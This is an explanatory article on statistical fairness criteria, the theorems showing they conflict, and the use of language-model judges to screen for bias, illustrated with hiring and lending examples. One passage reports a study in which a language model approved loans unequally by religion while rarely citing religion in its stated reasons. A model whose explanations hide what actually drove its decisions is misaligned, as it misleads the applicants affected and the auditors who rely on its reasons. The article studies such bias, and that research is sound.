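# Statistical fairness criteria and language-model bias screening: when formal guarantees are needed

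## Two ways to check a system for bias

Bias auditing checks whether an automated system treats people worse because of their sex, race, age, religion or membership of some other group. Numerical tests for bias go back to the debates that followed the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and machine learning revived them in the 2010s. Auditors can now check a system in two ways. They can test whether records of its decisions meet a statistical criterion, which is a condition on the figures for decisions, true outcomes and group membership. Or they can ask a language model whether the system's output looks biased.

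Suppose a firm receives 1,000 job applications, 600 from men and 400 from women. One program reads the applications and picks who gets an interview. A chatbot writes to every applicant, sending invitations, rejections and replies to questions. An auditor who counts outcomes asks for the program's log, sorts the applicants by sex and compares the share of each group that got an interview. This auditor doesn't use the letters. Another auditor gives each letter to a model judge, a language model instructed to decide whether a text, a pair of texts or a decision is biased. The auditor then collects the letters the judge flags, such as one that warns a mother about the long hours.

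Both methods appear in recent research. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) covers counting outcomes when the auditor cannot see inside a company's language model. The auditor sends the model queries and estimates from the answers whether every group gets the favourable result equally often. In *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*, Parziale and Palomba (2026) build the reading of responses into the product by having several language-model agents check each response for unfairness and revise it before the user sees it.

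### Counting decisions

If the firm's auditor also knows which applicants could have done the job, they can check the common fairness criteria using only four counts for each group.

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified, interviewed (true positives) | 240 | 112 |
| Qualified, rejected (false negatives) | 60 | 48 |
| Unqualified, interviewed (false positives) | 60 | 24 |
| Unqualified, rejected (true negatives) | 240 | 216 |
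| All applicants | 600 | 400 |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome in question. Here the outcome is being qualified, and the base rate is 50% for men and 40% for women. The selection rate is the share that receives the favourable decision, which here is an interview. The program interviewed 300 of 600 men (50%) and 136 of 400 women (34%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.68. The difference in base rates might explain some of the gap, but even among qualified applicants, the program interviewed 80% of the men and 70% of the women. It therefore fails both demographic parity (equal selection rates) and equalised odds (equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates).

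A firm can compute only the selection rates from the log alone. The other figures also require knowing how well each applicant did or would have done, which the firm seldom learns about the people it turned away.

Even selection rates are subject to sampling error, the chance variation between one sample and another. The auditor usually wants to know how the program treats applicants in general, and another thousand applicants would have produced somewhat different counts from the same program. A confidence interval expresses this variation as a range around the measured gap. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose ranges contain the true gap in about 95 of every 100 samples. For the firm, the standard error of the gap is √(0.50 × 0.50/600 + 0.34 × 0.66/400), or about 3.1 percentage points. The measured gap is 16 points and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the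 true gap could plausibly be anything from 10 to 22 points. A smaller firm that interviewed 30 of 60 men and 14 of 40 women would have almost the same gap, 15 points, but its interval would run from about minus 4 to 34 points, which includes zero.

A fixed cut-off, such as "investigate any gap above 10 points", treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000, as Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. They replace it with a test that adapts to group size, and they calculate the smallest group for which any result could count as evidence. If a system rejects 90% of people overall, the test can detect discrimination against a group at the usual 5% level only if the group has at least 35 members, even if all of them are rejected. A fixed cut-off can also miss a statistically significant gap when the group is large. In census data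 on income, they found a group so large that a gap below 10 points was significant.

### Reading letters

The same four counts describe a model judge's decisions, with "biased" in place of "qualified" and "flagged" in place of "interviewed". Sensitivity is the share of biased items the judge flags. Specificity is the share of unbiased items it does not flag. A judge that flags every item has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so neither number is very useful alone.

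Say that 50 of the chatbot's 1,000 letters are biased, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 40 of the 50 biased letters and 95 of the 950 others. The auditor reports that 13.5% of the letters are biased when the truth is 5%, and seven in ten of the flags are wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general relation, here with θ for the true share of biased items:

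flagged share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The flagged share equals θ only if the judge is perfect or its two kinds of error happen to cancel out. Specificity matters more when the bias is rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which one item in a thousand breaks a rule. In that case, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of the items that follow the rule will produce about as many false flags as true ones.

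A lack of flags from a judge can also be misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that checked automated transaction agents for defects and flagged nothing in one batch. Because the judge had low sensitivity, its near-zero rate did not show how many defects there were.

Looking for bias with a model judge is heuristic screening if the auditor does not know the judge's error rate on the task, even if the judge is excellent. Without knowing its sensitivity and specificity, the auditor cannot tell whether a flagged share of 13.5% means a true share of 5% or 15%. Medical statisticians, from whom the two terms come, often treat them as fixed properties of a test. *Is “no test is better than a bad test”?*, a paper on mass testing for Covid-19, says that they depend only on the test itself. That assumption is optimistic for a model judge, because figures from one task may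 not carry over to another.

In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that typos can change a judge's verdicts. They took 3,822 responses to questions that invite a stereotype about one of two named people, and asked four judges whether each response favoured one person, the other or neither. Then they added typos to about 30% of the words and asked again. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, switched from "neither" to one of the two people 240 times and in the opposite direction twice. For GPT-5.4, the counts were 30 and 24. An auditor using Llama-3.1-8B would therefore have found much more "bias" in carelessly typed messages. The experiment tested whether the verdicts were stable, not whether the original ones were correct.

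An auditor can use a heuristic to measure bias once its errors have been measured. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) measures a model judge's errors with a calibration set, which is a set of items labelled by both people and the judge. (This is unrelated to the fairness criterion called calibration.) Comparing the labels gives estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which the auditor can use to correct the raw flagged share and calculate a confidence interval for the result. These estimates also have sampling error, which is worst for sensitivity when true cases are rare. *Examining the effect of evaluation sample size on the sensitivity and specificity* simulated Covid-19 tests on 5,000 people at a time. The 95% interval for sensitivity reached down to about 91% when 1% of people had the disease, but stayed above 95% when 15% did. If 5% of the chatbot's letters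 are biased, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten biased ones, far too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity precisely.

### What "guarantee" can mean

A formal guarantee is a statement about bias that follows, under stated assumptions, from a proof or from a statistical procedure with a known error rate. People use the term for claims of very different strength.

Some guarantees are mathematical identities about a population. For example, the overall selection rate is always the average of the group rates, weighted by group size. At the firm, it is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 34% = 43.6%. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives the example of a system that selects 80% of one group and 40% of another. If the second group makes up a share π of the population, the overall rate is 0.8 − 0.4π, which falls from 80% to 40%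 as π rises from zero to one. The overall rate stays constant as π changes only if the two group rates are equal, which is demographic parity. These identities need no sampling assumptions because they describe the whole population, but applying them to a particular firm requires its true rates.

A guarantee can also be a claim based on a sample, with a known error rate, like the interval from 10 to 22 points. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, extend this to many groups at once, since an auditor who checks dozens of groups will find some gaps by chance. Their audit needs only a log of predictions and outcomes. In one example, they used the records of 6,781 people rated by COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. They divided these people into 58 groups by race, sex and age. Among those who had not reoffended, they flagged a group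 if COMPAS had rated its members high-risk at a rate more than 5 points above the average. The procedure limits the expected share of flags that are false to 10%.

The result depends on the records being independent draws from the population that the statement is about, and on the groups not being vanishingly small. The stated error rates hold only approximately, for large samples. Fifty applicants from one careers fair are not independent draws in this sense, and neither are the records in a log that covers only the months the firm prefers.

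Procedures also differ in what they certify. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) certify a system as fair when the confidence interval contains zero. The small firm above would pass under that rule, although its data are compatible with a gap of 34 points, and it would pass more easily if it kept fewer records. Cherian and Candès instead certify an upper bound on the disparity. For the small firm, that bound would be thirty-odd points, which would make it clear that a large disparity is still possible.

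Finally, a designer can build a constraint into the system while training it. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, let the user choose a measure of bad behaviour, g, and a tolerable probability of failure, δ. The learning algorithm a must then turn the data D into a model a(D) that satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm uses standard statistical tests on the data to bound its probability of failure. Thomas and colleagues tried this on 43,303 students, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. Ordinary methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The constrained algorithm kept the average errors for the two sexes within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) allows an algorithm of this type to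 return "No Solution Found" when there is too little data or the user's demands conflict, and notes that an algorithm that always returned this would trivially satisfy the guarantee.

A built-in constraint relies on the assumptions about sampling and on a further, demanding assumption that the people the system meets in use resemble those in its training data. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) warns that changes in the population can invalidate such guarantees. Taturyan and colleagues offer partial protection with a training method whose guarantee holds for any mix of groups, as long as the makeup of each group stays the same. The guarantee would still hold if a firm's share of female applicants rose from 40% to 60%, but not if its female applicants began to come from a different profession.

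### Allocation and language

The firm can wrong people by giving them fewer interviews or by writing to them in demeaning terms. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses the established terms for these, allocational and representational harms. Allocational harms arise when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as jobs, loans or care, unfairly between groups. Representational harms arise when it portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. Researchers have often cited one kind of harm as their motive but measured the other. Of 146 papers on bias in language technology, Blodgett and colleagues found 30 that gave allocational harms as a motive but only 4 with a technique for measuring or reducing them. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) observes that stereotyped language is often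 upstream of unfair allocation but can also do damage in its own right.

Counting suits allocation decisions because a single rejection almost never shows bias by itself, and the pattern appears only across hundreds of them. The auditor has to count final decisions. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, had ten open-weight models of the time score résumés and then simulated a firm that picks the top few. The difference between two groups' average scores barely tracked the difference in who got picked (a correlation of 0.13), while a measure of how often the model ranked a member of one group above a member of the other tracked it well (0.86).

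Reading a system's responses is a good way to find biased language, because nobody can list in advance every way a rejection letter can be condescending, and one condescending letter can hurt its recipient whatever the average letter is like. Reading is a poor way to find unequal allocation. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of loan applications that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decision differed within a pair, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one such pair, the model described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejected application and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approved one, and either explanation seems reasonable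 when read alone.

Comparing selection rates can also miss bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group because of one feature and penalises it because of another, so that the two effects cancel out and the selection rates match.

The two approaches can also be combined, as in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues. A language model reads 30 applications, suggests features that might sway the decision, and writes versions of each application with and without each feature. A statistical test then compares how many decisions flip in each direction, and the procedure caps the chance of any false finding across all the features at 5%. A bad suggestion therefore does little harm beyond wasting a test. A clumsy rewrite is more serious. If a rewrite meant to change only an applicant's religion also changes their apparent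 income, the test could detect a real difference in decisions that is wrongly attributed to religion. Arcuschin and colleagues use another language model to filter out such rewrites.

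## The mathematical criteria and what has been proved about them

The firm's hiring program fails demographic parity and equalised odds, but it nearly meets another criterion, that the men and women it interviews be equally likely to be qualified. Of those interviewed, 80% of the men (240 of 300) and 82% of the women (112 of 136) were qualified. The firm could argue that an interview offer therefore means the same thing for both sexes, and its arithmetic would be as sound as the auditor's. Since 2016, researchers have proved that such disagreements are almost unavoidable when groups have different base rates.

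### The criteria as conditional probabilities

Here A is a person's group, Y is the true outcome (1 if, for example, the person is qualified or repays the loan, and 0 otherwise) and D is the decision (1 if it is favourable). Some systems also produce a score S, an estimate of the probability that Y = 1. The selection rate of group a is Pr(D = 1 | A = a).

Demographic parity holds if, for any two groups a and b,

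Pr(D = 1 | A = a) = Pr(D = 1 | A = b)

Equalised odds holds if

Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), both for y = 1 and for y = 0

Equalized odds requires true positive rates (y = 1) and false positive rates (y = 0) to be equal across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, along with a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. A lender meets equal opportunity if people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, regardless of how it treats people who would default.

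Calibration within groups holds if, for every group a and every score s,

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines a risk score as calibrated if, in every group, the share of people with a given score who turn out to have the outcome equals that score. For example, 70% of the men who score 0.7 must have the outcome, and 70% of the women. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a looser definition, in which the share at each score must be the same in every group but need not equal the score.

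The firm's defence rests on predictive parity, a related criterion for yes-or-no decisions. It requires equal precision across groups, where precision is the share of favourable decisions that go to people who truly have the outcome. Chouldechova points out that calibrated scores can fail predictive parity once someone applies a cut-off. Suppose a lender uses calibrated scores and approves everyone above 0.5, and its approved applicants all score either 0.6 or 0.9. If one group's approved applicants are split evenly between the two scores, 75% of them repay. If nine in ten of the other group's approved applicants score 0.6, only 63% repay.

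Calibration requires both scores and true outcomes. Of these criteria, only demographic parity requires no true outcomes. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, consider this a practical advantage.

All of these criteria compare group averages. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, instead requires a system to treat similar people similarly. This requires a measure of similarity for the task, which Hardt and colleagues note can be difficult to define. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group and everything that membership influences, such as schooling or work history, had changed accordingly. Checking this requires a causal model of those influences, which decision records alone do not provide.

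### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. In group 1, 50% would repay a loan, and in group 2, 20% would. The lender's model approves 80% of the people who would repay in each group, and 80% of the people it approves in each group do repay. The two groups therefore have the same true positive rate and the same precision.

These figures determine each group's other rates. In group 1, 400 of the 500 people who would repay get loans. They make up 80% of approvals, so the lender approves 500 people, of whom 100 default. Since 500 people in group 1 would default, the false positive rate is 20%. In group 2, 160 of the 200 people who would repay get loans. They are again 80% of approvals, so the lender approves 200 people, of whom 40 default. Since 800 people in group 2 would default, the false positive rate is 5%. The selection rates are 50% in group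 1 and 20% in group 2.

The same steps work for any numbers. A group of n people with base rate p has np members with the outcome, and the system finds np × TPR of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. If the precision is PPV (short for positive predictive value), there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Dividing the false positives by the n(1 − p) people without the outcome gives Chouldechova's identity for the false positive rate:

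FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group 1 and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group 2. When the true positive rates and precision are equal, only p/(1 − p) can differ between groups, so unequal base rates force unequal false positive rates unless the system makes no false positives. The ratio between the false positive rates equals the ratio between the groups' values of p/(1 − p), which is 4 for the lender and would be 1.5 for base rates of 50% and 40%, like those at the hiring firm. The identity also explains much of the dispute over COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, whose critics cited unequal error rates while its developer cited equal precision.

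The lender can satisfy other criteria by treating group 2 differently, but each choice has a drawback. The table compares three policies for group 2, all with a true positive rate of 80%, while group 1 stays the same.

| | Group 1 | Group 2, equal precision | Group 2, equalised odds | Group 2, demographic parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% | 42.5% |
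| Precision | 80% | 80% | 50% | 32% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% | 32% | 50% |

Under equalised odds, half of the loans in group 2 go bad. Under demographic parity, about two-thirds do.

The lender could also keep precision at 80% and equalise the false positive rates, but the true positive rates would then differ. Lowering group 1's false positive rate to 5% would reduce its true positive rate to 20%, so the lender would refuse 400 of the 500 people who would repay. Raising group 2's false positive rate to 20% is impossible at that precision, because 160 bad loans would require 640 good ones and only 200 people in the group would repay.

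Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They consider calibration within groups and two conditions that extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in every group. Balance for the negative class means the same for people who do not have it. They proved that a score can satisfy all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

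The proof takes little algebra. In a group with base rate p, let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The average over the whole group is (1 − p)x + py. If the score is calibrated, this average must equal p, because at every score the share of people with the outcome matches the score. So

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

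The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. With the lender's base rates, x = 1 − y in group 1 and x = (1 − y)/4 in group 2. Both equations can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means that everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone who would default scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and there would be no conflict.

When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but not every score does. Giving everyone the shared base rate as their score always meets them, but doesn't help a lender decide whom to approve. The theorem applies to any scores, including those a person assigns. The same algebra shows that calibrated scores violate demographic parity when base rates differ, because each group's average score equals its base rate.

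Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. A compromise between the conditions can still be tolerable when base rates are fairly close. In Florida data on defendants, where the base rates were 51% and 39%, Chouldechova found that letting precision differ by up to 5 percentage points between groups allowed a wide range of error rates.

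A weather example in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) shows why calibration can conflict with criteria based on error rates. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in city A and on two in city B, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But the dry days had a forecast of 80% in city A and 20% in city B, which violates balance for the negative class. Nobody could have told the dry days from the wet ones in advance. Error rates are calculated by grouping people by an outcome that the decision-maker did not know at the time, so a group with a higher base rate tends to have higher scores even among members who turn out not to have the outcome.

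Demographic parity and equalised odds also conflict. Bargh and colleagues start from the fact that a group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups with base rates p₁ and p₂ have the same true and false positive rates, subtracting one selection rate from the other gives

gap in selection rates = (p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR)

The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. If those two rates are equal, the system selects people with the outcome at the same rate as people without it, so it is no better than a lottery. For the lender under equalised odds, the gap is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points, which is the difference between the 50% and 32% in the table. The gap grows as the system gets better at distinguishing people with the outcome from people without it, and with perfect prediction it equals the difference in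 base rates. Bargh and colleagues credit a 2020 paper with a similar result on base rates, and add the lottery exception and a way to graph the trade-off.

This matters for auditors who have no outcome data and therefore check only selection rates. Bargh and colleagues give the example of a bank that shortlists 30% of mortgage applicants among both young and experienced workers, whose base rates of reliable payers are 10% and 33%. Because the bank shortlists 70% of the reliable payers in both groups, it must also shortlist 26% of the unreliable payers among young workers, compared with 10% among experienced ones. The bank would pass an audit of selection rates despite these unequal error rates, while a bank with equal error rates would fail. Bargh and colleagues recommend investigating whether base rates differ before drawing conclusions from selection rates alone.

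### Enforcing equalised odds

A lender can impose equalised odds on an existing model without retraining it. Hardt and colleagues do this by randomly changing some of the model's decisions, with probabilities that depend on the applicant's group. Changing a trained model's outputs in this way is called post-processing.

Take the lender's original model, with true positive rates of 80% in both groups and false positive rates of 20% and 5%. In group 2, the lender now confirms each of the model's approvals with a probability of 96% and reverses each of its rejections with a probability of 16%. The group's rates become

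TPR = 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.16 = 80%

FPR = 0.05 × 0.96 + 0.95 × 0.16 = 20%

Both now match group 1. If the two kinds of mistake are equally costly, this is the best the lender can do by adjusting these decisions. But it helps nobody in group 1 and lowers the share of correct decisions in group 2 from 92% to 80%. The lender makes about 120 more bad loans and no more good ones. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, equalised odds requires a system to classify everyone as poorly as the group it classifies least accurately.

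For yes-or-no decisions and two groups, finding the best probabilities is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, with four unknowns. A score gives the lender more options, because each cut-off produces its own pair of true and false positive rates. Moving the cut-off traces a curve of these pairs. The curves for different groups may not meet at a useful point, but the lender can reach points below a group's curve by using two cut-offs, approving everyone above the higher one, refusing everyone below the lower one and drawing lots in between. Equal opportunity doesn't need a lottery, because a different fixed cut-off for each group can match the true positive rates.

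Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, divided into four racial groups. Their hypothetical lender profited from an applicant only if the chance of default was below 18%. They compared each policy with one that chose the most profitable cut-off for each group:

| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
| --- | --- |
| Same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
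| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

These figures measure profit, so they depend on how much a default costs the lender compared with turning away a customer who would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues regard the lost profit as partly an advantage, because it falls on the lender, which can reduce it by collecting better information about the groups it predicts badly. With a single cut-off for everyone, the badly predicted applicants are harmed instead, and they can do nothing about it.

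They also prove that if the original score is close to the best possible one, the adjusted decisions are close to the best decisions that satisfy equalised odds. They assume the rates in each group are known. A lender has to estimate them from past borrowers, so its adjusted decisions will satisfy equalised odds only approximately, and less closely for small groups. The lender also has to know each applicant's group and treat people with the same score differently because of it.

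Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, adapted post-processing to language models that companies offer only as a service. Earlier methods required retraining the model or reading its internal state, which users of a closed model cannot do. Some researchers had instructed the model to assign labels equally across groups, with inconsistent results. Xian, Wan and Zhao use the model only as a source of probabilities. To predict income, for example, they give it a multiple-choice question about whether a person earns more than $50,000, then ask for the person's race, assuming each income answer in turn. They record the probability the model assigns to each option and correct these probabilities using labelled examples. A small separate classifier, trained to satisfy the chosen criterion, then makes the decision.

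The questions about race allow the classifier to work without being given the applicant's group. Earlier theoretical work had shown that the best classifier under such fairness criteria depends only on the probabilities of the outcome and of the group. Leaving out the questions about group usually worsened the results. One exception was the data on reoffending, where the answers predicted race poorly.

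Xian and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, covering income, reoffending, occupations and toxic comments, with three open models and one closed model, GPT-4o. It generally gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than leaving the bias uncorrected. In a separate test on one income dataset, using two of the open models, the method beat classifiers trained on the raw data when given fewer than about 1,000 labelled examples, but it stopped improving with more.

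The method still requires a company to collect training examples labelled with both true outcomes and group membership. Any guarantee comes from those examples and the small classifier, and it covers only the classifier's decisions. If the same language model also writes letters to applicants, the letters could be as biased as before. Xian and colleagues say it is unclear whether reducing stereotypes in a model's language would make its decisions fairer by a statistical criterion.

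### Groups within groups

A system can satisfy a criterion for men and women, and for black and white people, while failing it badly for black women. In an extreme example from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), a population has equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and a classifier selects people as follows:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
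| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor finds equal selection rates when comparing the sexes and when comparing the races. If half the people in each of the four subgroups are qualified, the classifier also satisfies equalised odds for sex and for race separately, even though it rejects every qualified black woman.

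Kearns and colleagues found milder versions of this after applying ordinary machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which common bias corrections, including post-processing, often satisfied a criterion for each attribute separately but left substantial violations for combinations of attributes.

Twenty protected attributes can produce more than a million combinations, many of which will contain too few people for a reliable estimate, so checking every combination is impractical. An auditor also cannot demand fairness for every possible set of people because, as Kearns and colleagues observe, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. The auditor has to limit the search to subgroups that a reasonably simple rule can describe, such as "women over 50 with a disability".

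Kearns and colleagues prove that even this limited search for a badly treated subgroup is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance whenever a good rule of a given kind exists. This is computationally hard in the worst case, even for very simple rules, so an auditor should not expect a fast method that always finds a violation when one exists.

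Ordinary prediction methods often succeed in practice on problems that are hard in the worst case. The proof shows that any method that solves the learning problem on a particular dataset can also audit that dataset. An auditor can trust a violation found this way after confirming it by counting decisions in fresh records. If the search finds nothing, the auditor cannot conclude that every subgroup is treated fairly, because the method may have missed a violation.

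Kearns and colleagues turned the search into a training method. One algorithm produces a classifier, another searches for the subgroup it treats worst, and the first revises the classifier in response. They applied the method to a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, and obtained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups while keeping some predictive value. The version with a proven bound on its running time assumes a perfect search at each step. They ran a faster version that used simple regression for the search, so their results are experimental evidence and don't guarantee that every subgroup is treated fairly.

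Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, applies the same idea to scores. Calibration within groups would still let the lender give everyone in group 2 a score of 0.2 and refuse them all. Since 20% of the group would repay, the score is perfectly calibrated, but the 200 people who would repay get no loans. Multicalibration requires the score to be approximately calibrated on every sufficiently large subgroup that a rule in a chosen family can identify. The family might contain all combinations of four attributes, or all small decision trees. If steady employment identifies many of the people in group 2 who would repay, the lender can no longer give everyone in the group 0.2. The subgroups may overlap and need not be defined by race, sex or any other protected attribute.

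The algorithm starts with any score and looks for a subgroup in which people with a given score have the outcome noticeably more or less often than the score predicts. It shifts those people's scores towards the observed rate and searches again, until it finds no such subgroup. The number of corrections has a fixed upper limit. Because each search depends on the results of earlier ones, the algorithm could fit quirks of its data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much the result can depend on any one person's record.

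The labelled data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, so by this measure a million subgroups need about twice as much data as a thousand. Computing time is the greater obstacle because it grows in proportion to the number of subgroups, unless they have structure that the algorithm can exploit. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the problem is again as hard as weak agnostic learning.

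Unlike equalised odds, multicalibration hardly reduces accuracy. For any chosen set of models, if deviations from perfect calibration of up to α are allowed, some multicalibrated score has an average squared error within 6α of the best model's. Large corrections to the score make its predictions more accurate because they remove systematic mistakes.

Multicalibration doesn't resolve the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. The true probabilities are multicalibrated, but they would usually give unequal error rates to groups with different base rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend unequal error rates in cases such as genetic testing. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and lowering their risk estimates to equalise error rates would make the test less useful to them. The researchers accept that lending may be different,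 because past discrimination may have reduced a group's ability to repay.

### Choosing a criterion and trusting the labels

The theorems establish which criteria can hold together, but Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one over another. The choice cannot be determined from the data either, as Hardt and colleagues prove by constructing two situations with different causes but identical statistics.

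In one situation, an insurer's most accurate score combines an applicant's driving record with the language they speak at home, which stands in for ethnicity. Adjusting the score to satisfy equalised odds removes the language and leaves the driving record, ending what looks like ethnic profiling. In the other, a lender's most accurate score is income alone, which differs between ethnic groups and directly determines who can repay. Here the same adjustment adds or subtracts points for ethnicity, which is a form of affirmative action.

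Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that outcomes, group membership, original scores and adjusted scores have the same joint distribution for the insurer and the lender. Any criterion based only on these quantities must therefore give the same result for both. Even with data on language, driving and income, an auditor could not tell the two cases apart without knowing what the variables meant or making assumptions about what causes what. Hardt and colleagues conclude that failing their criterion is a reason to investigate, but passing it does not prove a system fair.

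Every criterion except demographic parity also relies on the recorded outcome being the true one. Chouldechova warns that this is doubtful for reoffending, because researchers see only the offences that come to the authorities' attention. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Hiring data have a similar weakness if "qualified" means that a past manager approved of the candidate, since the manager may have been biased.

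If label errors differ between groups, a system can pass every accuracy test against those labels and still be badly wrong. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 40% and 20%. A tool that predicted these records perfectly would be multicalibrated, and it would satisfy both calibration within groups and equalised odds, because perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to the impossibility theorem. But it would rate twice as many people high-risk in the group whose reoffenders are caught more often, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Measured against actual reoffending, its true positive rates would be 80% and 40%.

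## Whether the criteria capture fairness

A system that fails equalised odds might not be treating anyone unfairly, even if every recorded outcome is correct. Philosophers ask whether a criterion is necessary for fairness, so that every fair system satisfies it, or sufficient, so that every system that satisfies it is fair. Much of the recent debate concerns an argument about coins.

### People, coins and rooms

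*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which each person receives a random biased coin, labeled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. A simple predictor uses the number on each person's label as their risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

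Room A has 12 people with 0.75 coins and eight with 0.125 coins. Room B has ten people with 0.6 coins and ten with 0.4 coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels state, ten of the 20 people in each room get heads. The base rates are therefore equal, so the incompatibility theorems do not force the criteria to conflict. Even so, the predictor's results differ between the rooms:

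| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Hedden lists eleven criteria from the literature, and the predictor violates ten of them, including demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. It satisfies only calibration within groups, because in both rooms the share of people with a given score who get heads equals that score.

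Hedden argues that a criterion is necessary for fairness only if every fair predictor satisfies it, and that this predictor is perfectly fair, so none of the ten criteria is necessary. By "fair", he means that the predictor does not wrong individuals because of their group. His argument is about predictions, and someone could still use a fair prediction to make an unjust decision.

Hedden concedes that the rooms are unlike races. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and being there does not affect anyone's coin. Real groups with equal base rates probably have more similar spreads of risk. But one counterexample, even an unrealistic one, is enough to refute the claim that a criterion is necessary for fairness.

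### Why error rates differ

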